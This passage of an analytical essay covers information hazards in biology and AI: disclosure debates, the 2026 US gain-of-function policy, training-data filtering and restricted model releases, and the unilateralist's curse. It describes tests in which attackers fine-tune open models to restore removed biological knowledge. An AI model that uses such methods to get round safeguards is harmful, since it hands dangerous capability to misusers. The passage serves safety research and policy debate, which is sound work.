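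This looked responsible, but it left few other laboratories able to work on a treatment or check the claim. Laboratories that later received strains of the bacterium found that the toxin was less novel than the Californian team had reported and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The alarming part of the report was therefore not an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, which covers only true information.

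Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure would probably have been better. Their reasoning rests only partly on hindsight, since toxins are hard to spread widely and the worst case was more a terrorist weapon than a global catastrophe. But the case fits poorly with their own advice to be cautious when a hazard is uncertain, because the Californian team's caution prolonged the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues partly allow for this by adding that information which clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

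### Horsepox and Esvelt's proposals

In 2018 a research team reported that it had assembled the horsepox virus from commercially bought pieces of DNA. The worry was about smallpox, a relative of horsepox. In an article the same year, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the episode an information hazard and cited Bostrom's paper for the idea.

Specialists already knew that such a virus could be made, since other scientists had assembled much larger genomes. The news coverage explained the implications to everyone else. In Bostrom's typology this is mainly an attention hazard, although Esvelt uses only the general term. He does not say whether the benefits of the work justified the risk, but he objects that scientists debate safety after the event.

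Esvelt blames competition among scientists. They hide their plans so that rivals cannot publish first, and so they lose the chance to hear that a project is dangerous. If colleagues had known about the horsepox work, they might have suggested assembling a virus of similar size with no deadly relative. Esvelt also suggests that the team could have reported on horsepox as a vaccine without mentioning the virus's origin. That suggestion is less convincing, because other scientists could not properly assess or repeat a vaccine study that concealed its origin.

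He makes three main proposals:

- **Confidential early review.** Experts from several fields, without conflicts of interest, would examine any plan to build a self-replicating virus that can infect mammals. Grant reviewers or national boards could do this before the experiment starts.
- **Screening of DNA orders.** In 2018 screening was voluntary, and firms with about 20 per cent of the market did not take part. Esvelt wants nearly all firms to check orders against a shared database of hazardous sequences. Encryption would hide both the customer's order and the database, and each expert who added to the list would be unaware of what the others had added.
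- **Restraint in citation.** Authors would avoid citing or linking to hazardous details, even public ones, because each link makes them slightly easier to find.

An attacker could use any list of dangers as a menu, and the screening proposal directly addresses that weakness. Esvelt estimates that governments could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion that the United States spent on biodefence. Journals could also refuse papers that relied on unscreened DNA. The White House has since issued a screening framework. It covers purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA and of the benchtop machines that make them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Esvelt had called for controls on both, but this does not show that officials took the idea from him.

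Esvelt follows his own rule on citation. In one paragraph he claims that the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions are freely available online, then points out that he has deliberately given no sources. As a result, readers cannot check the claim from his article.

His team had made a different choice about gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population. Before describing a version based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2014, the team consulted experts from various fields. They agreed that the technology would be difficult to misuse because it spreads slowly over generations, is easy to detect by sequencing, and can be overwritten by a later gene drive. They also agreed that people should have a say in research that could alter shared ecosystems. So the team published, and called for openness and laboratory safeguards from the start.

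The two positions are consistent. Openness favours defenders in the case of gene drives, which give them time to notice and respond, but not in the case of pandemic viruses, which may not give them that time. Expert consultation is only a partial safeguard, because the team that wants to publish also picks the experts. Esvelt worries about how easily a precaution can fail. One well-meaning scientist can release a hazard irretrievably, a problem that Bostrom and two colleagues had analysed as the unilateralist's curse.

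Esvelt's article is stronger evidence that the concept spread to biology than the paper by Lewis and colleagues, because Esvelt was a working biologist outside the Oxford institute and used the reasoning as well as the term.

### "Dual use" and "information hazard" in official texts

International officials have mostly kept the older language of "dual-use research". The WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), subtitled "Mitigating biorisks and governing dual-use research", offers governments and scientists values, tools and mechanisms for preventing harm from accidents, carelessness and deliberate misuse. The WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) still uses those terms, and warns that many researchers may not recognise when their own work could be misused. The National Academies found much the same among American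 biologists in 2017.

The term "information hazard" is easier to find in the work of individual specialists. In *Biotechnology Risk Assessment & Mitigation* (2025), a set of slides hosted by the National Academies, Benjamin Trump argues that information matters more as skill and materials become less of an obstacle to doing harm. He distinguishes people who should not receive dangerous information from those who need it, such as biosafety officers trying to prevent accidents and officials deciding what to fund. He recommends "mixed teams of technologists and devious bastards" to spot the hazards. The opinions are his own, so the slides do not show that the Academies have adopted the term.

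In May 2024, the US government issued a new policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens, which was due to take effect a year later, according to the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, describe it as "introduced, and then quickly rescinded". An executive order required agencies to revise or replace it.

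The White House approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition of those consequences covers substantial harm to health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and adds that the effects "could include an information hazard".

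The policy puts Bostrom's term into a rule that binds scientists with federal funding. But it neither defines the term nor cites him, and it seems to change the meaning, since Bostrom's information hazard is a risk of harm and the policy's is one of the harmful effects. If reviewers act on the phrase, a project that meets the first condition could lose its funding because of what its results would teach people, even if the organism never left the laboratory.

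The policy mentions dual-use research of concern only in the titles of the documents it replaces. It replaces that term with "dangerous gain-of-function", not "information hazard". *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) points out that most of the seven outcomes go back to the report by Fink's committee. The policy's content therefore owes more to biology's debate in the early 2000s than to existential-risk studies.

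The policy is much stricter about experiments than about publication. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research, and safeguards for a risky project can include telling journals about it before submitting a paper. Editors, however, are told only that they "could consider" more stringent review, which leaves them about as free as they were in 2003. ASPR (2026), the health department's office for emergency preparedness, states in a summary with the same title that the policy is not intended to impede publication. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, although a design may be a hazard before anyone builds the agent.

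### Mirror life

Two footnotes in the policy extend the ban to creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued against creating them. Wain-Hobson calls the footnote "excellent" and in line with what many of those scientists had in mind.

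The scientists' warning, like any public warning, could have helped attackers as well as defenders, but it came early. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, so the warning gave an attacker little to use at once, while funders still had time to turn projects down. The answer to the first of Lewis and colleagues' questions was yes here, and the government restricted funding within two years. It is too soon to know whether the publicity also gave someone a harmful idea.

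### What scientists object to

Falkow's 2003 complaint came back in 2026. The new policy replaces a list of agents with a general assessment of risk, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that its vague wording will complicate the rules. The policy does clarify that an experiment has "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with more than trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely.

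Clearer lines have drawn criticism too. The article *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the government drew hard boundaries around certain pathogens when it should have treated science as a social process. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a clear boundary around risky biology, and treat lists as prompts for extra caution. The dispute is hard to settle because lists and judgement have different weaknesses. Scientists can check a list in advance to see whether a rule applies to them, but it will omit dangers that nobody thought to include. They can use judgement to catch those dangers, but under the 2026 policy a scientist who fails to recognise and report one may lose federal funding for up to five years.

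Other scientists fear the loss of vaccines, drugs and early warnings. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the new restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) raise a similar concern. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and agencies can request a faster review in an emergency. Caution over botulinum toxin H hindered a countermeasure, but the Californian team could release the toxin's sequence later, whereas a useful experiment stopped by a funding ban produces no result to release.

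Under the 2026 policy, a review body of officials and experts will judge borderline projects. It has to name its members and report on its recommendations every year, but it may leave out information that could compromise security, so outsiders will see how often it turns projects down but won't always be able to check why. Esvelt's screening database would be even harder to hold to account. He wants third parties to verify that the servers work as promised, but they would not see the list, so a scientist whose order was refused might struggle to contest the decision.

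Informal secrecy has the same problem. Some effective altruists who work on biological risk have complained that people use the term "info hazard" to shut down discussion, even of public information, and then decline to explain because the explanation might be hazardous too. People can also impose secrecy for their own benefit. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the toxin case in which Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to impede competing researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives".

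## Information hazards in AI research and model release

The American policy of July 2026 does not regulate most purely computational work, so it gives AI developers little guidance on hazardous information. Developers face a different problem from journal editors, who judge one paper at a time and whose readers still have to find each paper, understand it and connect it with others. A language model learns to produce text from an enormous collection of documents, which may include thousands of papers. It can combine these papers and explain the result to a beginner, even if each paper was harmless on its own.

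Developers have to decide what a model should learn, who may use it, and what to publish about it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor users and cut them off. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can run or alter the model, and the company cannot take it back.

### GPT-2 and early publication norms

Some AI researchers were keeping results private before any model seemed dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on controlling advanced AI, described new research in its *2018 update* (2018) as "nondisclosed-by-default". This policy reversed usual scientific practice by requiring a reason to share a result rather than to withhold it. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall. The institute was not really an outsider adopting ideas from existential-risk studies,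 since Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 drew much more attention. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI at first published only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company explained that people might use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released four sizes over nine months, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

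OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse as it released GPT-2 in stages, which made it more confident about releasing the larger versions. This finding doesn't show whether the delay prevented misuse or was unnecessary. GPT-2 also only partly fits Bostrom's concept of an information hazard. OpenAI was mostly worried about false text, which his definition excludes, although the model's weights resemble a blueprint that enables harm.

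OpenAI presented the release partly as an experiment in "responsible publication" and discussed possible norms with other researchers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release remained contentious. It works only if the developer can keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

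### Removing hazardous text from training data

A developer could avoid some of these problems by leaving the dangerous material out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

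The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words), changing only the data. Their strict filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which eliminated 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so that only 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents were removed. The second program used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

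The team measured the result with public multiple-choice biology questions, a harmless stand-in for questions about biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models knew much less than the unfiltered one, and they did no better than chance on a harder version of the test that did not show the options together. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

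They also tested whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by altering an open model. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biological text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could resist. The researchers concede that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms, but they think the harder task for an attacker would be obtaining good data, since the stand-in questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

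Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that it encounters after training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend adding other safeguards, though none of the defences they tried resisted every attack. They also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Filtering seems to suppress precise facts better than general behaviour, such as writing abusive text, so it is best suited to what Bostrom called data hazards.

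O'Brien and colleagues mostly write about "dual-use" knowledge, but they also mention "infohazardous datasets" without explaining the term, as if AI researchers would know it. They applied the same reasoning to their own work by not releasing the documents their filter removed, since filtering had gathered the dangerous ones in one place.

Developers of biological models have adopted data filtering more openly than the large AI companies. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it their preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins. Several large companies had also mentioned filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that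 none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged success.

### Biosecurity data levels

Filtering dangerous data out of an open model's training set protects less if anyone can download that data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) therefore propose controls on the data. They point out that Evo 2 and ESM3 performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers excluded viral data, which suggests that such data are important for building a dangerous model. Their scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI system could learn from them.

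| Level | What an AI system could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of concern; this level covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | Changes that make viruses with pandemic potential worse than known natural strains |

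Level 0 data would stay unrestricted, and the controls would tighten with each level above it. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments", in which an approved scientist sends code to a secure computer that holds the data and gets back only results that have been checked. Health researchers in England already work with medical records this way. The weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data would also have to stay inside the environment.

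The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It also assumes that a model needs detailed experimental data, such as measurements of how well a virus binds to human cells, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Some existing models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread or survive. If future models do this well enough, much of the danger would lie in data at the lower levels, and the proposal acknowledges that the scheme would then need revision.

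The authors took their inspiration from the protection of private data, not from Bostrom. Their name for the category echoes "dual-use research of concern", and the levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, though the two scales do not correspond. As the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes, American guidance had already asked data repositories to balance openness with privacy and the protection of sensitive data. Yet several of the authors work at the Johns Hopkins centre that introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk", so they were close enough to existential-risk studies to know its vocabulary. They may have expected biologists to respond better to biology's own terms.

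The idea has support among scientists. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal is meant to keep most biological data open. Managed access can also be used to increase sharing. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes it partly because American biological data are scattered across incompatible collections.

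Such controls might delay research in an emergency, a worry that a University of Virginia scientist raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), while praising the proposal and a companion framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative for access to biological AI tools. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which addresses the worry for data collected after officials recognise the outbreak. This exemption helps less with earlier research on related viruses, which can make a fast response possible, so the scheme would also need quick approval of ordinary requests.

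### Restricted release in 2026

AI companies applied similar controls to whole models in 2026, mainly because of the models' computer security abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a pilot that would give people access to stronger capabilities according to their identity and how far OpenAI trusted them. The company explained that a request to find flaws in code could come from the code's owner or from a thief. Refusing every such request would obstruct the people who repair software, so OpenAI proposed to judge the user as well as the request.

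Anthropic went further in April by withholding a model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that these abilities were the main reason for the decision, and that the company's scaling policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations received access.

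In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but at first limit its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even on tasks with no obvious connection to security.

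Biology has since become a stated reason for restriction too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is highly capable in cybersecurity and biological research and is available only to vetted organisations. On 6 October Anthropic also expanded its programme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access.

The term "information hazard" does not appear in the announcements of Trusted Access, Project Glasswing or Astra's safeguards. The companies drew on coordinated disclosure, the software industry's practice of reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Anthropic cited the usual limit in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026): 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix is available, whichever comes first. OpenAI likewise reported that it was telling the maintainers of the affected software about two flaws Astra had found.

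Coordinated disclosure is a better argument for keeping the flaws secret than for restricting the models. A flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once users have installed the fix, and the disclosure deadline pushes the software's maker to produce one. No such deadline applies to releasing a model. Anthropic said it would release models as capable as Mythos Preview more widely once it had strong enough safeguards, but the company itself decides when they are strong enough. The comparison is weaker still in biology, because there is no equivalent of a software patch that could be sent to everyone to protect them against a new virus.

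### Power, checking and commercial motives

A company that restricts a model also chooses who benefits from it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic expanded the group to about 200 in June but declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). OpenAI did not name Astra's testers either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a small hospital is as likely to get access as a large bank.

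The companies can reply that an open release would give attackers the same power. Anthropic has also tried to help organisations with less money. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software. These are reasonable answers to the charge of favouring the rich, but the company still decides who gets access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large-scale security work of this kind. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed something more specific five years earlier, a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model.

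Restriction also makes a company's claims harder to check. Soon after the April announcement, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* observed that the wider security community could not verify Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Some evidence has since come from outside the company. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Independent security firms did most of the assessment of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, and 90.6 per cent were real, though only 62.4 per cent were as serious as rated. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that conceals the details but lets others confirm later that the company had them.

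This is better than asking the public to trust the company, but Anthropic selected the testers and reported most of their results. The 2021 proposal for a neutral board addressed this problem too. Testers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish anything unflattering, and would have less to fear if somebody else controlled it.

The commercial objection is that safety gives a company a respectable reason for secrecy it already wants. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, after which participants would pay. Calling a model too dangerous for the public also makes it sound worth buying. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and some independent observers accepted its reasons, including the developer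 Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

A company can have a commercial motive for withholding information that is also dangerous to release. The objection that secrecy serves commercial interests is strongest where secrecy does little for safety. For example, a company could publish its criteria for access, or the share of its training data it filtered out, without helping an attacker much.

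The benefit of any restriction also depends on other developers. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had predicted in February that open-weight models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available. One open release could undo everyone else's restraint, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Until then, restriction gives defenders a head start, whose value depends on how fast they can fix the flaws they find. By 22 May, software maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

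## The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is a bias in groups where any one member can act for everybody. Suppose several well-meaning scientists each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each asks whether publishing the method would do more good than harm. Even if publication would be harmful, it happens as soon as one of them overestimates the benefits, so the most optimistic person decides for the group. AI companies are in a similar position when each decides whether to publish a model's weights.

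Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the problem in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, and published a revised version as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Their clearest historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

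### The model

N agents are each deciding whether to undertake a project whose true value to the common good, V, is unknown to them all. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and she goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

Suppose V is negative, so the project would do harm. An agent correctly holds back if her error is too small to lift her estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

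P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a project with V = −1, an agent acts wrongly only if her error is greater than 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent acts wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises quickly as the number of agents grows.

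| Number of agents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone acts | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

The chance that at least one member of a group will undertake a harmful project approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors in judging the project have a maximum size and even the largest error couldn't make it look good.

The agents in this model are unselfish and as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Bostrom addresses people who mean to do harm separately, in his vulnerable world hypothesis. The bias arises because a pessimist can only refrain from acting, and somebody else may still act. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. As a group grows, the average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest estimate tends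 to get further above it.

The result depends heavily on the agents' errors being independent. If all the agents make exactly the same error, they all act or none do, and the chance stays at 16 per cent however many agents there are. Real groups fall between these two cases. Virologists read the same journals, and twenty people who took their opinion from one expert are closer to one agent than to twenty. When people's errors tend to go in the same direction, the figures in the table are upper limits. The 2013 version acknowledges in a note that real agents are likely to share information, and that allowing for this would need a far more complex model.

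### Auctions and vetoes

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays. A rational bidder allows for this by bidding less than her estimate. The main difference is that a bidder wants a bargain for herself, whereas the unilateralist is trying to benefit everyone. Bidders also have a better chance of learning from the mistake, since they lose their own money.

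The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, with the sign reversed. If a project has a value of +1 and needs the consent of five agents, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them wrongly refuses. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest mistakes. Someone who blocks a project that all her colleagues support has the same reason to doubt herself as someone who launches one that they all oppose, so the curse is not an argument for caution in general.

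### The principle of conformity and three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who could launch or block a project alone should become less likely to do so, by an amount expected to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

The most obvious way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This isn't always possible, because the agents may not know who the others are. If the dispute is about whether to reveal dangerous information, sharing it may itself do the harm. People also often still disagree after a full discussion.

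Agents who cannot communicate can each set a higher threshold for acting. Like a careful bidder, an agent asks what it would mean if she were the only one willing to go ahead. The others' reluctance would be evidence that she had overestimated the project, so she should act only if it still looks good after allowing for that. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold assuming that project values and agents' errors in estimating them each follow a standard normal distribution, and that everyone uses the same threshold. The best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With four agents and a threshold of 1, the chance that someone launches a project worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent. The chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead also falls, from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

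This requires each agent to estimate how many others there are and how wrong they are likely to be, and to assign a numerical value to the project. Bostrom and colleagues concede that doing so might typically be infeasible.

The third remedy is deference, in which an agent keeps her own opinion but leaves the decision to someone else. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest agent decide, reduces the risk to that of a single agent. More realistically, agents could obey existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If they can't vote, each could act only if she expects that a majority would approve.

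The table below applies the same assumptions to a group of five.

| How five agents decide | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each uses the best threshold, about 1.1 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

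Voting does well because one badly wrong estimate cannot decide the outcome, but it does not correct an error that the voters share.

Institutions can also have authority over too few actors. If each country makes its own law on a risky technology, the most optimistic country will permit it, and the curse reappears between governments. Scientists have sometimes built a new institution instead. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

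Deciding who should vote is also difficult. A vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. But a vote of everyone affected would include many people who know little about the project. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open.

### Ellsberg's leak

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Others with clearance to read them could have done the same, but most presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have had to keep the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues accept that keeping them secret looks like the wrong answer.

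"The Unilateralist's Curse" responds that the imaginary electorate could be wider. Perhaps the American public, or opponents of the war in other countries, would have voted for the leak. But a leaker who may choose the electorate can choose one that agrees with her. The public also hadn't read the documents. The paper's 2013 version suggests imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the contents, but that comes close to asking the leaker for her own opinion, which the principle was supposed to restrain.

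A better defence is that the case doesn't fit the model. In a comment on an essay about the curse, one reader pointed out that most of those who kept quiet had been involved in the conduct the papers revealed. They were poor judges of the common good, and their errors probably went in the same direction, so we can infer little from how many there were. This defence saves the principle but limits it to cases where the other people's motives and independence can be trusted. Somebody who badly wants to act will often persuade herself that they can't be.

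The 2013 version also includes the worry that the principle would help powerful groups stick together. If the bosses of a criminal cartel believe they are working for the common good, each might suppress his doubts out of respect for the others. The published version omits this example.

### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical evidence may not support their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In 2013 they wrote that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing for our argumentation". The 2016 version omits Galileo but keeps the general admission.

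They reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, or that past societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse helped by counteracting that deference. The 2013 version adds that humanity may simply have been lucky, because its pursuit of science was in effect one long gamble that happened to turn out well.

The last two replies lead to different advice. If unilateralists were lucky, people should adopt the principle now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse could make things worse unless the deference has also gone. Bostrom and colleagues think it largely has in science, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

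*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, the essay on which the reader commented, disputes this. It argues that people still face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to lawsuits and lost promotions, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of beneficial unilateralists include Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, it argues that the dangers are already well known and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. It says people who favour restraint should argue from specific harms.

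That last request is reasonable, since the curse gives someone a reason to discount her own estimate but no information about the project. The list of heroes is weaker evidence because it includes only people whose decisions turned out well.

The model is also compatible with a good historical record of unilateral action. If project values again follow a standard normal distribution, good and bad projects are equally common. Five agents who each act on their own estimates then produce an average value of 0.21 per opportunity, compared with zero if they never acted, 0.28 for one agent alone, and 0.33 if the five used the best threshold. A long list of beneficial mavericks therefore does not refute the argument without evidence that the same people would have done less good with a somewhat higher threshold.

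Stuart Armstrong, who wrote a technical report on the curse for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2012, asked in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) where the problem matters in practice. He thought the argument had "the advantage of being true" but that institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on for testing, since later stages exist to catch the dangers. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of these attempts fail.

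Armstrong identified three areas where these protections are weak: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He gave leaded petrol as a case of poor regulation, because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to catch the pollution it caused. He placed future AI in all three areas. His test is more useful than a general principle of conformity because it depends on whether anyone could correct the mistake afterwards, which people can investigate.

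### Geoengineering and the "free driver"

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Bostrom and colleagues use it in one of their opening examples, in which nineteen countries decide against spraying and the twentieth goes ahead.

Economists reached a similar conclusion by another route. Weitzman (2012) described geoengineering as a "free-driver" problem in a working paper, a year before the Oxford working paper. He later published it as *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015). He credited Thomas Schelling with seeing in 1996 that the low cost of geoengineering reverses the usual climate problem. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave it to others. Spraying particles might cost only about $8 billion a year, so one country could do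 it alone, and the country that wants the most cooling would set the temperature for everyone.

In Weitzman's model, no country makes a mistake. Each has a preferred level of geoengineering, and without rules the highest preferred level prevails. He assumes that a country loses λ for each unit above its preferred level and 1 − λ for each unit below it. He proves that total losses are smallest under a voting rule that requires a share λ of the votes to raise the level and 1 − λ to lower it. He suggests a λ of 3/4, which treats too much geoengineering as three times as bad as too little.

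For example, suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 units of cooling. Without rules, they all get 8. Under Weitzman's rule, four of the five would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is more than the three-quarters required. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so that proposal would fail. One country would prefer to return to 0, but it has only one-fifth of the votes and needs a quarter, so the level settles at 1.

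The two models imply different remedies. Under the curse, countries want the same thing and would mostly agree if they pooled their evidence. Free drivers would still disagree even with perfect information, because a hot country and a cold one want different temperatures, so they need a vote, a bargain or a threat. Real disputes over geoengineering would probably involve both mistakes and conflicting interests, but conflicting interests seem likely to be the larger part, so Weitzman's free-driver model fits better.

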